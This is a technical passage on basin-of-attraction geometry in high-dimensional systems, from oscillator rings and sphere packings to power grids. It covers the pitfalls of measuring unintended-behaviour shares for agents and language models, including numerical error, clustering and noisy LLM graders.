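The sine terms are the same as in the swing equation, but the oscillators have no inertia. They can settle into synchrony, with all phases equal, or into a *twisted state*, in which each phase is ahead of the last by the same amount and these gaps add up to q full turns around the ring. Synchrony is the case where the winding number q is 0. A twisted state is stable only if the gap is less than a quarter turn, so |q| must be below n/4. For n = 83, this gives 41 stable states.

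### Two incompatible measurements

In 2006, Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan drew random starting points from the whole state space of a ring of 80 oscillators and counted how many reached each twisted state. The share that reached the state with q twists followed a bell curve, proportional to e^(−kq²) for some constant k.

Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod (2017), in *The size of the sync basin revisited*, doubted that such a sample could represent so large a space. With 83 oscillators, dividing each phase into steps of 0.5 radians gives about 10⁹¹ cells, far more than any program can visit. They also pointed out that the winding numbers of random starts already follow a bell curve before the simulation begins. The standard deviation was 2.63 at the start and 1.63 after the ring settled, and the initial and final winding numbers had a correlation of 0.47. The result might therefore partly reflect how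 the starts were drawn.

They measured outwards from each twisted state instead. They displaced the phases in 1,000 random directions, increasing the displacement in small steps until the ring no longer returned. For positive q, the distance to the edge was roughly proportional to 1 − 4q/n. Treating each basin as an n-dimensional box of that width gives a volume proportional to

(1 − 4q/n)ⁿ,

which approaches e^(−4q) as n grows.

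For n = 83, the bell curve implies that the basin of q = 6 is about 43 times smaller than that of q = 4, while the box formula implies that it is about 38,000 times smaller.

### Most of the volume is far away

Zhang and Strogatz repeated both measurements on a ring of 83 oscillators. Measuring outwards again made the basins look compact, because the ring stopped returning to its twisted state at about the same distance in almost every direction. But nearly all the random starts were farther than this from the twisted state they eventually reached, so most of each basin was beyond its supposed edge.

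All 41 boxes together covered at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. A box can cover this little without being narrow, because the fractions it spans in each phase multiply. A box that spans 39% of the range of each of the 83 phases contains only 0.39⁸³ ≈ 10⁻³⁴ of the space.

Random sampling doesn't have this problem. Its standard error doesn't depend on the number of variables, so having 10⁹¹ cells doesn't make it less precise. The bell curve fitted the estimated shares of the common states much better than the exponential law did.

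Zhang and Strogatz also followed straight lines outwards from the attractors. Along a typical line, the ring stopped returning to the attractor at some distance but returned again from further away. None of 100 lines from the synchronous state stayed entirely in its basin, but at every distance some of them were inside it. They compare the basin to an octopus, with a rounded *head* around the attractor and long, thin *tentacles* that wind through the rest of the state space and contain nearly all the basin's volume.

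In a two-dimensional slice of the state space through the twisted state with q = 15, the other basins surround the central one in layers, and the winding number decreases outwards. In a slice through a random state, the basins appear as fragments, although each one is a single connected region in the full space.

### Why a few basins can't all be compact

A simple count suggests that this isn't peculiar to oscillators. Let the state space be a box with sides of length L in n directions, and suppose each basin fits inside a smaller box with sides of length ℓ. The smaller boxes have volume ℓⁿ, so filling the space takes at least

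(L/ℓ)ⁿ

basins. With ℓ = L/2 and n = 83, that is about 10²⁵ basins, but the ring has only 41 attractors. For 41 equal boxes to fill the space, each would have to span about 96% of the range in every direction. Unless the number of attractors grows exponentially with the number of variables, at least some basins must extend well beyond any such compact box.

A basin can extend far across the state space without having tentacles. Suppose a robot succeeds whenever it starts to the left of a wall and fails whenever it starts to the right. Its two basins extend across the full range of every other variable, such as speed and battery charge, but the boundary between them is flat. The basin in a system with a single attractor fills the whole space and also has no tentacles.

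Zhang and Strogatz acknowledge such exceptions but expect tentacles to be typical when a high-dimensional system has a modest number of attractors, because tentacles are the least constrained way of filling the space. That argument is plausible for a network of similar parts, but it seems weaker for an agent whose failures depend on one or two variables, as in the robot example.

### Proofs for a modified ring

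Groisman (2026), in *The Tentacles Landscape*, proved much of this for a ring with a different coupling. The force between neighbours has to keep increasing until their phases are half a turn apart, whereas the sine increases only up to a quarter turn. A force equal to the phase difference, taken between −π and π, meets this condition.

With such a coupling, a gap between neighbours never grows past half a turn. The winding number could change only if a gap passed half a turn, so it stays the same throughout the run. The basin of the twisted state q is therefore the set of starting states with winding number q, apart from some with zero total probability.

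The basin's size then follows from adding random numbers. In a uniform random start, n − 1 of the gaps are independent. Measured in turns, each is uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2, with a variance of 1/12. The winding number is their sum, rounded to the nearest integer, so for large n it approximately follows a normal distribution with variance n/12. This gives

share of basin q ≈ √(6/(πn)) × e^(−6q²/n),

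for winding numbers up to the order of √n. Delabays and colleagues had suspected that the starting winding numbers were influencing the result. In this model they determine it completely, but that isn't a sampling error, because they also determine which basin each start belongs to.

Groisman also proved how far the basin extends. Three distances describe the basin of the synchronous state:

- **The nearest edge** is π/√2 ≈ 2.2 away, however many oscillators there are. The shortest way out moves two neighbours a quarter turn in opposite directions, until they are half a turn apart. For other twisted states, this distance is (π/√2)(1 − 2|q|/n).
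- **The first exit in a random direction** is typically about (π/2)√(n/ln n) away. A random direction spreads the displacement over all the oscillators, so the total can become much larger before any one gap reaches half a turn.
- **A typical start** is about 1.814√n away. Each phase differs from its value at the attractor by an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and π. The mean square of this difference is π²/3, and its square root is 1.814.

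| Oscillators | Nearest edge | Typical first exit | Typical start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 51.8 | 181 |

The last two columns come from formulas for large n, so the values for 83 oscillators are rough. With 83 oscillators, a typical start is only about 2.4 times as far away as the first exit, but a ball 2.4 times as wide in 83 dimensions has more than 10³¹ times the volume.

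Almost every infinite straight line from a twisted state also passes through every basin, and the fraction of its length in each basin equals that basin's share of the space. Groisman points out that this alone isn't evidence of tentacles. Phases repeat after a full turn, so an infinite line wraps around the space and would have equal length in each half even if the space were simply divided in two. A better test is the straight segment from a twisted state to a random start, which is too short to wrap around. With n oscillators, this segment crosses about n/4 basin boundaries (about 21 for n = 83), whereas it would cross at most one if the space were divided into two halves.

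Researchers do not yet know which of these results about shape hold for the original sine coupling. In *The size of the sync basin resolved*, Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025) gave a partly rigorous argument for the bell curve that covers the sine. The winding number can change at first, but it settles after a time proportional to ln n. By then, only oscillators close to one another have become correlated. In simulations with 1,280 oscillators, those more than about six places apart were essentially uncorrelated. The final winding number is therefore a sum of many nearly independent parts, so its distribution is again a bell curve.

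The constant depends on the coupling. For 83 oscillators, the modified ring has a standard deviation of about 2.63, and about 15% of starts end in the synchronous state. With sine coupling, the standard deviation is 1.63, which implies a share of about 24%. Simulations of sphere packings suggest basins of a similar shape, although Groisman notes that solver errors produced some of the fine detail in them.

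### Compact basins in a swarm

*Rare but stable* (Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti, 2026) reports stable states whose basins seem to have no tentacles. The states occur in a model of *swarmalators*, which are oscillators that move around and whose positions and phases influence each other. Each swarmalator interacts with all the others instead of only its neighbours, which is called *mean-field coupling*.

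The model has many stable patterns that none of a million random starts reached. To test a pattern, the researchers started the model in it and added a random kick to every position and phase. The model returned to a twisted pattern with winding number q after kicks with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46/√(q² + 1), or 0.21 radians for q = 2. With larger kicks, the probability of return fell to zero and remained zero even when the kicks were as large as the differences between random starts.

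They ran the same test on a ring with neighbour coupling. The system still returned to its original state after some very large kicks, but a second, small kick changed the outcome in about half of these cases, as one would expect if the distant starting points lay in thin tentacles of the basin. The researchers attribute the difference to neighbour coupling, which lets the oscillators rearrange locally in ways that mix the basins.

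The comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The hidden swarmalator patterns belong to large continuous families of states, so a disturbance can move the swarm to a slightly different state, where it stays. Their basins have no volume in the full state space. The counting argument applies only to basins that together fill the space, so these patterns don't contradict it. They do show that a local test can also overstate a state's importance, because a pattern can persist after every small disturbance even though almost no random starts lead to it.

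### Measuring volumes that random starts never hit

Random sampling can't measure a basin that fills 10⁻³⁰ of the state space. Physicists sometimes need such volumes to count the stable arrangements of a system, by dividing the total volume of the state space by the average volume of a basin. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (Casiulis and Martiniani, 2024) explains how to calculate basin volumes and uses a cube in d dimensions as a test because its true volume is known.

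Suppose the cube extends from −1 to 1 in every direction. The largest ball that fits inside it fills 79% of the square in two dimensions but only about 10⁻⁷⁰ of the cube in 100 dimensions. In d dimensions, most of the cube's volume is towards the corners, at a distance of about √(d/3) from the centre, or 5.8 for d = 100. Drawing points from a ball large enough to contain the whole cube also fails to give a useful estimate of the cube's volume. At d = 30, an estimate from 100 million points was essentially zero, because almost none of the ball's volume is in the cube.

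The method uses random walks that stay inside the shape:

1. Attach each walk to the centre by an imaginary spring, and reject any step that would leave the shape. For a basin, the centre is the attractor.
2. Give the springs different stiffnesses. A stiff spring keeps its walk near the centre, while a loose one lets it explore the corners or tentacles.
3. Let walks with similar stiffness swap positions from time to time, so that a walk stuck in one corner can get back to the centre and explore another.
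4. Use the overlap between neighbouring walks to estimate a chain of volume ratios, beginning with a volume that is already known.

For a spring of stiffness k, the weighted volume is

v_k = ∫ e^(−kr²/2), taken over the shape,

where r is the distance from the centre. With no spring, k = 0 and v₀ is the volume itself. For a slightly different stiffness k′, the ratio v_k′/v_k equals the average of e^(−(k′ − k)r²/2) over the walk with stiffness k. The walks can estimate each such ratio accurately because neighbouring walks visit similar places. Casiulis and Martiniani took the ball inside the cube as the known volume. In 100 dimensions, about 70 ratios of 10 would be enough to link it to the cube. Their own calculation combines the data from all the walks at once, which is more accurate than multiplying separate ratios.

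As in multilevel splitting, the method estimates one tiny probability as a product of moderate ratios. The number of walks needed grows in proportion to d, while the number of random points needed for plain sampling grows exponentially. With a similar total number of samples, the error stayed below 10% up to 500 dimensions, where a random point in the surrounding ball has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁶ of landing in the cube.

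The method needs much more computation for a real basin than for a cube. A program can check whether a point is in a cube by looking at its coordinates, but for a basin it has to simulate a run after every step of the walk. In 100 dimensions, the researchers used 64 walks of 500,000 steps, which would mean 32 million runs for a basin. Done one at a time, these would take about two months for a power grid that needs 0.16 seconds per run, and about 1,800 years for an agent that needs half an hour. The evaluator must also know the attractor beforehand, so they can't use the method to discover an unknown failure.

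Few evaluators will need such precision, because a basin with a share of 10⁻³⁰ adds almost nothing to the probability of failure if the start distribution is uniform. The tentacles that matter most for testing belong to basins that random starts reach often.

### Testing an agent beyond small disturbances

Suppose the ring of 83 oscillators were an agent and synchrony its intended behaviour. Once synchronised, it would recover from every sufficiently small disturbance, so a local test would show 100% recovery. But under a uniform μ, only about 24% of starting states lead to synchrony, so the unintended basin share is about 0.76.

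Measuring outwards from a known failure can be just as misleading. The box around the twisted state q = 1 covers less than 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, but about a fifth of random starts end in that state. An evaluator who estimated the basin's size from the box would dismiss one of the most common failures.

Local tests are still useful when disturbances are small. If a warehouse robot's only disturbances are light bumps from trolleys, μ is concentrated near normal operation and a local test samples the right states. But the result may not hold for larger disturbances, such as a restart in an unfamiliar room with an old memory. Many variables then change at once, and the new state may be far outside the head of the intended basin. The evaluator therefore has to draw some starting states directly from these situations.

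The line test that Zhang and Strogatz used is easy to adapt. An evaluator could disturb the agent in 100 directions, at 20 sizes in each, and record where all 2,000 runs end. If the robot recovers from a displacement of one metre, fails from two metres and recovers again from three, its intended basin has no single safe radius in that direction. A test that stops at the first failure, like the one Delabays and colleagues used, would miss the recovery at three metres. The disturbances must also produce possible states, so for many agents they would have to follow a curved path instead of a straight line.

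### Whether trained agents have such basins

The states that occur in deployment may fill only a thin part of the state space, in which case the volume of a basin in the full space says little about the risk. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, give some support for this objection. They proved that, over a short time from a fixed start, the states a learning agent reaches concentrate near a surface with at most

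2d_a + 1

dimensions, where d_a is the number of action variables. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and a very wide neural network with one hidden layer. For a simulated cheetah with six motorised joints, the limit is 13. In four simulated robot tasks, the estimated dimension of the states that trained agents visited was below this limit and far below the number of state variables.

This is a good reason not to use a uniform μ over the full space, but distant basins can still be a problem. Tiwari and colleagues recorded agents in ordinary runs, and a shove or a corrupted memory could move an agent off the surface. The counting argument can also matter in as few as 13 dimensions. If each basin were a box half as wide as the space, filling the space would take 8,192 basins, and many agents probably have far fewer attractors.

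No one has proved that trained agents have basins with tentacles, either. Groisman's proof relies on a winding number that never changes, and a typical agent has no known equivalent. The closest evidence comes from neural networks that store patterns. In *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing*, Kong and Lai (2026) studied recurrent networks with mostly fixed random connections and a trained output layer. Each network had learned to reproduce several repeating patterns and ran on its own, using its output as its next input.

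In a network with six patterns, all 1,200 random starts ended in one of the six, and each pattern attracted a substantial share. But the region around each pattern from which the network reliably returned was small. Outside these regions, starts that led to different patterns were mostly so finely mixed that a tiny change to a start could alter the outcome. In a network with ten patterns, making these changes 100,000 times smaller reduced the fraction of altered outcomes by only about a fifth. Kong and Lai found a similar structure in a recurrent network trained by backpropagation, but they caution that one example doesn't show how common it is. None of these networks was an agent acting in an environment.

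Their experiments also provide an argument against judging reliability by basin volume. When they fed a network a short piece of one pattern, the input pulled its state towards the head of the matching basin, wherever it had started. Less than a twentieth of the pattern's period was enough. The required time was about

(1/λ) ln(d₀/r),

where d₀ is the initial distance from the pattern, r is the radius of the head, and λ is the rate at which the input shrinks that distance. Predictions from this formula differed from the measured times by 0.65 steps on average. Kong and Lai conclude that the radius of the head is a better guide to reliable recall than the total volume of the basin.

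If someone scrambles a robot's memory, a few seconds of camera images could overwrite it before the robot does anything wrong. The closed-loop map f includes these observations, so basin stability counts such a recovery correctly if the evaluator runs the agent in its environment. Testing the agent's network on its own could make a harmless memory fault look like a large failure basin.

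## Errors from the simulator and from labelling where a run ends

A basin estimate counts how many runs end in each behaviour, so it depends on the simulator that produces the runs and on the rule that labels where they end. Some errors from these sources cancel out over many runs, but others shift the estimate in one direction, and adding runs doesn't remove that shift.

### Fractal boundaries and riddled basins

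A simulator keeps a limited number of digits, so the run it follows differs slightly from the true one. For a start close to a basin boundary, this tiny error can put the run on the wrong side. Wagemakers describes a way to measure how common such starts are:

1. Place small balls of radius ε at random in the state space.
2. Simulate several starts in each ball, and call the ball uncertain if they reach different attractors.
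3. Find the fraction of uncertain balls, f(ε), for several values of ε.

Usually f(ε) is proportional to ε^α, where the *uncertainty exponent* α is the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the boundary. In a plane, a smooth boundary has dimension 1, so α = 1, and ten times more precision leaves a tenth as many uncertain starts. A *fractal* boundary has finer detail at every scale and a dimension between 1 and 2. One much-studied map has a boundary of dimension 1.8, so α = 0.2, and reducing the uncertain starts to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.2) = 100,000 times more precision. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) found α ≈ 0.07 for another map, the Hénon map, where the same reduction takes more than 10¹⁴ times more precision. Standard double-precision numbers have only about 16 digits.

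A picture isn't enough to identify a fractal boundary. The basins of a pendulum swinging over three magnets look fractal, but Wagemakers notes that their boundary is smooth at very small scales.

Even with a fractal boundary, most starts have a neighbourhood that lies entirely in one basin. In a *riddled* basin, a random draw from any neighbourhood of any start has a positive probability of landing in a different basin. Basins that riddle one another are *intermingled*. *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) reports α ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ for one riddled system, so halving the uncertain fraction would take about 400,000 more digits of precision in the starting state.

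### Wrong outcomes but correct shares

Schultz and colleagues tested whether basin stability can still be estimated in such systems. They began with a damped pendulum under a periodic push:

dφ/dt = ω

dω/dt = (7/4) cos t − 0.1ω − sin φ.

The pendulum has four main attractors, two in which it rotates and two in which it swings back and forth, and their basins have fractal boundaries. The researchers simulated the same starts at different numerical precisions, up to 16 digits. Some of the 50 fixed starts ended in a different attractor when the precision changed. But when they estimated the basin shares from 1,000 starts, most estimates stayed within one standard error of the 16-digit result.

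Rounding errors probably cancel across runs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs are so sensitive that, with rounding, each is equally likely to reach either of two attractors. The number of runs that reach a given one then has a standard deviation of 5, or 0.005 as a share of all runs. The sampling error for a share near one half is 0.016, about three times as large.

The errors did not cancel out in the second test, a map of the complex plane with three intermingled basins. The estimated shares differed from the 16-digit estimates by up to 50%, with no trend as precision increased. In a smaller region containing no attractor, the shares varied by up to about 20%. Near one of the attractors, where its basin fills more of the space, the variation stayed almost within the standard error.

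The errors may be large because each attractor lies on a line. A run can come extremely close to this line before moving to another attractor, and rounding may put it exactly on the line, where it stays.

Schultz and colleagues suggest a simple check that doesn't require knowing the shape of the basins:

1. Estimate the share at the highest available precision, giving S_h.
2. Repeat the estimate at a lower precision, preferably from the same starts, giving S_l.
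3. Compare |S_h − S_l| with the sampling error, which is the standard error of S_h.

If the two estimates differ by less than the sampling error, rounding has no significant effect. For example, with 1,000 runs, estimates of 0.30 and 0.31 pass this check because their difference of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling error of 0.0145. With 100,000 runs, the sampling error falls to 0.00145 and the same difference fails. An evaluator who adds runs therefore has to repeat the check.

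For a trained agent, the check should vary only the precision of the simulated environment. If the deployed policy uses 16-bit numbers, its rounding is part of the policy, so a more precise version is a slightly different agent.

Some trained agents are sensitive enough for this to matter. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that every learning method it tested produced chaotic motion in simulated walking and running tasks, so almost identical states soon led to very different runs. Two of the methods produced stable motion in simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole. Two runs can differ in every step while the robot keeps walking in both, so the chaotic motion doesn't show that the agents' basins have fractal boundaries.

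### Solvers that find the wrong basin

Rounding errors are usually small. A simulator that takes large steps to save time can make much larger errors. *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* (Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani, 2026) reports such errors for soft disks squeezed into a box. From any starting arrangement, the disks push one another apart until their energy reaches a local minimum. The basin of a minimum is the set of arrangements from which the steepest downhill path in energy leads to it.

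Following this path accurately is slow, so researchers commonly use *optimisers*, which reach a minimum faster by leaving it. One popular optimiser, FIRE, adds momentum, and another, L-BFGS, estimates how the landscape curves. To find the true outcomes, Suryadevara and colleagues used an accurate equation solver and tightened its error tolerance until the minima it reached stopped changing.

The researchers then compared the methods on 10,000 random starts. The optimisers' accuracy fell exponentially with the number of disks, and above about 64 disks they almost never found the right basin. For 128 disks, the researchers also mapped a two-dimensional slice of 800 × 800 starts, and neither optimiser assigned any of them correctly. The optimisers broke smooth regions into small, scattered pieces. The boundaries in such slices had an average dimension of about 1.3 with the optimisers and 1.1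 with the accurate solver, so the apparent fractal structure came mostly from the optimisers' errors.

The optimisers overestimated the volumes of the basins that the researchers measured, and the bias grew with the number of disks, so these errors didn't cancel as the pendulum's did. Momentum probably carries some FIRE runs over a ridge into a neighbouring basin. Since the basins together fill a fixed space, the optimisers must underestimate other basins. The researchers measured only five basins for each number of disks, and their selection favoured large ones, so it is less clear how the error affects basins of ordinary size.

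More samples can't repair this. Let S be the true share and S′ the share under the faulty solver. The estimate approaches S′ as N increases, and its mean squared error is

(S′ − S)² + S′(1 − S′)/N.

Only the second term shrinks as the number of runs grows. If S = 0.10 and S′ = 0.13, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.034, so its error range will usually include the true share. With a million runs, the standard error is 0.0003, so the estimate will be very close to 0.13 and its error range will almost certainly exclude the true share.

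An evaluator can check for this bias by rerunning a sample of starts with shorter and shorter simulator time steps until the outcomes stop changing. The time between the agent's actions must stay the same, because an agent that acts more often is a different closed-loop system. The sample should include starts far from normal operation. The optimisers were accurate close to a minimum and began to fail in the tentacles of its basin, so a test that used only starts near normal operation could miss the bias.

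Suryadevara and colleagues also urge caution about claims of fractal basins in machine learning. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025), for example, proposes that riddled basins in the space of network weights are one reason training outcomes are hard to reproduce. The warning seems weaker here, because networks are trained by an optimiser that takes discrete steps. A fractal pattern produced by those steps is a real feature of training, even if the exact downhill path would give smooth basins.

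### A simple and a detailed model of the same grid

An accurate solver doesn't help if the equations leave out something important. The swing equation, for example, treats the voltage at each node as constant. *The impact of model detail on power grid resilience measures* (Auer, Kleis and colleagues, 2018) compares the swing equation with a model that adds two voltage variables per node.

For most nodes of the Scandinavian grid, single-node basin stability hardly changed, but a few nodes became much less stable. Most artificial grids behaved similarly, although in some almost every node changed. The researchers used 200 disturbances per node, which gives a standard error of up to 0.035, so chance could explain the small changes but not the large ones.

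The comparison probably understates the difference, because Auer and colleagues left out cases where an operating state was stable under the swing equation but unstable when voltage could vary. For such a grid, the swing equation would give an estimated probability of returning to a state that the grid can't maintain.

Survivability barely changed between the models. The largest frequency deviation usually comes in the first swing after a disturbance, before the slower voltage changes have much effect. A simulator can therefore be reliable for the first part of a run but predict the wrong end state. For example, a robot simulator that leaves out motor heating might predict the first minute well but fail to predict that the robot stops after an hour.

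The slowly changing voltage can also make a run look settled too soon. In one run, the frequencies approached their normal values, but after about 100 seconds the voltage drove the grid into a new, chaotic transient, and the grid ended in a different state. Auer and colleagues attribute this to a state that attracts the grid in phase and frequency but repels it in voltage. Their disturbances changed only phase and frequency, so the run came very close to this state and took a long time to leave. A program that stopped after 50 seconds and checked only the frequencies would have recorded a recovery.

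### Finding attractors by recurrence

If an agent's attractors are unknown, a program has to find them first. The grid method in Wagemakers's catalogue comes from *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (Datseris and Wagemakers, 2021). It detects runs that keep returning to cells they have already visited. By default, the program records an attractor after 100 consecutive steps in such cells. It then follows the run further to label the attractor's cells, so that it can assign a later run to the same attractor after only a few steps in those cells.

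The user doesn't need to tell the program how many attractors there are or whether they are fixed points, cycles or chaotic sets, but the result depends on the settings. In a small atmospheric model with three attractors, two are so close together that the program would merge them on a grid with fewer than 100 cells per variable. If the time step is too short, a run spends several steps in one cell, so a slowly moving robot could look as if it had stopped. *Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems* adds that the method can mistake a long transient for an attractor, or count one attractor twice if the thresholds are too low.

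An agent's memory can also cause a run to be mislabelled. A robot that counts its laps around a shelf and leaves after the third returns to the same positions on each lap, but its state differs because the count has changed. A grid that covers only positions could therefore mislabel the run as a permanent loop. Adding the memory to the grid solves this in principle, but Datseris and colleagues warn that the method becomes slow in systems with 100 to 1,000 or more dimensions, and many recurrent agents have memories of that size.

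### Grouping runs by how they end

For very large systems, a program can instead describe the last part of each run by a few numbers, called *features*, and group the runs into clusters. *Alternate states and intermingledness in complex high-dimensional systems* (Datseris, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 259 runs of an ocean model with almost a million variables. Experts had already sorted the runs by hand into five states, checking some of them with simulations of more than 20,000 years. The program found the same five states, using features such as the strength of the Atlantic circulation and the temperature of the North Atlantic. It found only four when the researchers turned off an option that searches for clusters within each cluster.

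Clustering can also split one attractor into two. Runs that take longer to converge may still have different features from the other runs, and the program then counts them as a separate state. Badly chosen features can instead merge different behaviours. A robot parked in an exit and one driving back and forth across it have the same average position. The program can separate them only if it also uses a feature such as the standard deviation of position.

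If clustering splits one failure into two, the unintended basin share stays the same, provided the evaluator labels both parts as unintended. Merging a failure with intended behaviour is worse because it can hide the failure completely. An evaluator can guard against this by watching several runs from each cluster, especially runs near the cluster's edge. Checking the results with a second method also helps. Clustering and recurrence tend to fail in different ways, and Datseris and colleagues obtained similar results from both for a trained recurrent network with 500 nodes.

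Once the attractors are known, a simpler program can assign each run to the first one it comes close to. The program can't identify new attractors, but it gives a separate label to runs that never come close to a known one. If many runs get this label, the list of attractors is probably incomplete or the time limit is too short.

### Unsettled runs and real robots

Suppose that, of 1,000 runs, 950 reach intended behaviour, 20 reach unintended behaviour, and 30 haven't settled when the simulation stops. The unintended share of the sample is between 0.02 and 0.05. Leaving out the 30 runs gives 20/970, or 0.021, but this assumes that they would reach unintended behaviour at the same rate as the others. An evaluator should continue these 30 runs, along with some that seemed to have settled, since the power-grid example shows that a run can leave a state after appearing to settle there. Software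 like that of Morr and colleagues, which records how long each starting state takes to converge, helps in choosing the new time limit.

An evaluator can test the simulator by running the agent from the same starts in simulation and in reality. The two unintended basin shares can't differ by more than the fraction of starts with different outcomes. If the outcomes differ for 4 of 200 starts, the shares in that sample differ by at most 0.02. The evaluator can also use the average difference between the outcomes to correct the simulated share, just as with a classifier's predictions.

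A single wrong transition can redirect many runs, as the change to state 1 did in the ten-state example, so checking individual steps isn't enough.

### Graders that make mistakes

For many kinds of behaviour, no simple formula can decide whether a run ended badly. Evaluators then ask a person or a language model to read or watch each run and grade it. Suppose the true unintended basin share is 1%, and the grader flags 90% of unintended runs but also 2% of the others. The expected share of flagged runs is

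0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288,

or about 2.9%. That is almost three times the true share, and about 69% of the flags are false alarms.

If d is the detection rate, a the false-alarm rate and p the share of runs flagged, then p = dS + a(1 − S). Solving for S gives

S = (p − a)/(d − a).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, the formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true share.

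The correction needs accurate values of a and d. If the evaluator wrongly sets a to 2.5%, the corrected share falls to 0.4%, and at 3% it becomes negative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms dominate the relative error when the behaviour is rare. Estimating a from 500 intended runs labelled by people gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, more than half the share the evaluator wants to measure.

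Published corrections have had this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates for a film data set was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the share of flagged cases is below the grader's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Such a zero is weak evidence that the behaviour never occurs, especially since that false-alarm rate comes from 3 errors in 94 cases. The formula is also unstable if d is close to a, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the grader then flags good and bad runs almost equally often.

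For rare failures, it's often easier to have people check every flagged run. Out of 10,000 runs in the example, the grader would flag about 288, and people would confirm about 90. Dividing 90 by 10,000 and then by the detection rate of 0.9 gives 1% again, and this calculation doesn't require the false-alarm rate.

Human checks of flagged runs can't find the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that graded agents handling customer transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and on one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that when a grader misses this much, a flagged rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate. If the grader's detection rate d is known, an evaluator who sees no flags in n runs can still adjust the upper bound on the true rate from 3/n to 3/(dn). With d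 = 0.2, 3,000 runs without a flag rule out only rates above about 0.005, instead of 0.001.

A single detection rate can also be misleading, because some failures are easier to recognise than others. A grader might flag every robot that blocks an exit but none that delivers parcels to the wrong shelf. If the labelled examples are mostly blocked exits, the measured detection rate will be close to 1 even if wrong deliveries are much more common among all runs. The evaluator therefore needs a separate detection rate for each unintended regime, but can't measure one for a regime no one has recognised yet.

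## Language models and conversations that settle into patterns

A robot's state is a fixed list of numbers, so a program can check whether a run has returned to an earlier state. The state of a language-model agent is mostly text that gets longer at every step. Researchers have still found that conversations and long tasks often settle into recognisable patterns, and a few have counted how often each pattern occurs.

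### What the state includes

*Mimosa Framework* (2026) describes how such an agent usually runs. The model generates text, a program extracts an action from it and carries it out, and the result is added to the *context*, the text the model reads at the next step. The run ends when the agent takes a terminal action, such as submitting an answer.

The state includes the context and anything else that can affect a later step, such as stored memory, the files the agent has edited and the condition of its tools. In a conversation, it also includes the state of the other party, which for a second model means its context and instructions. The start distribution μ therefore has to cover files, memories and conversation partners as well as prompts. No one can record a person's full state, so evaluators often use another model to play the user.

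If every step adds text, the full state never recurs, so even two models that repeat the same sentence forever are not strictly in a cycle. The counting argument for finite state spaces applies only if the program drops old text once the context is full. Even then, the first exact repeat could take extremely long, because there are 10^500,000 possible contexts with 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words) in each of 100,000 positions.

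Language models usually draw each token at random. If every token has a nonzero probability, the agent can eventually leave any loop, and its only permanent attractors are the states in which the task has ended. Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, which could make a loop permanent. Because an agent in a loop may leave it later, a basin share needs a time horizon. The evaluator must also label each ending as right or wrong, because submitting a wrong answer ends the task as permanently as submitting the right one.

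In practice, researchers replace the full state with a summary of behaviour, such as the topic of the last few messages. They treat the agent as in a regime while the summary stays within a chosen range. But the summary doesn't determine what happens next. Two conversations with the same last message can continue differently because their earlier text differs, as with the robot that counts its laps. The evaluator therefore has to test separately whether the pattern lasts.

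### Paraphrases that alternate

Repeated paraphrasing avoids most of these problems, because the model sees only the latest version of the text. If P is the model's paraphrasing step, then

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ),

and the current text Tₙ is the whole state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, repeated this step 15 times on 1,000 English sentences. In each round, the model generated ten candidates and the program kept the most probable one, which removed much of the randomness.

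The texts tended to alternate between two similar groups of wordings, so each version resembled the one two rounds earlier. Wang and colleagues measured this with

τ = 1 − (average difference between Tᵢ and Tᵢ₋₂),

where the difference is the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. A text that stopped changing altogether would score 1, so τ alone can't distinguish a two-step cycle from a fixed point. The better evidence for a cycle is that even-numbered versions resembled one another more than they resembled odd-numbered ones.

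Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible, so the previous version is always a valid paraphrase of the current one. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth. When they also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

The two-step pattern persisted when the researchers changed the prompt, switched between models and made sampling more random. They also edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Some of this fall may come from the edits themselves.

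These results are good evidence for a regime of alternating paraphrases, but they don't give its basin share. An average τ of 0.8 could mean that every sentence nearly repeats, or that most repeat exactly and some keep changing. The editing test doesn't measure the basins of individual cycles either, because an edited text could move to a new cycle and still have the same score.

### Models talking to themselves

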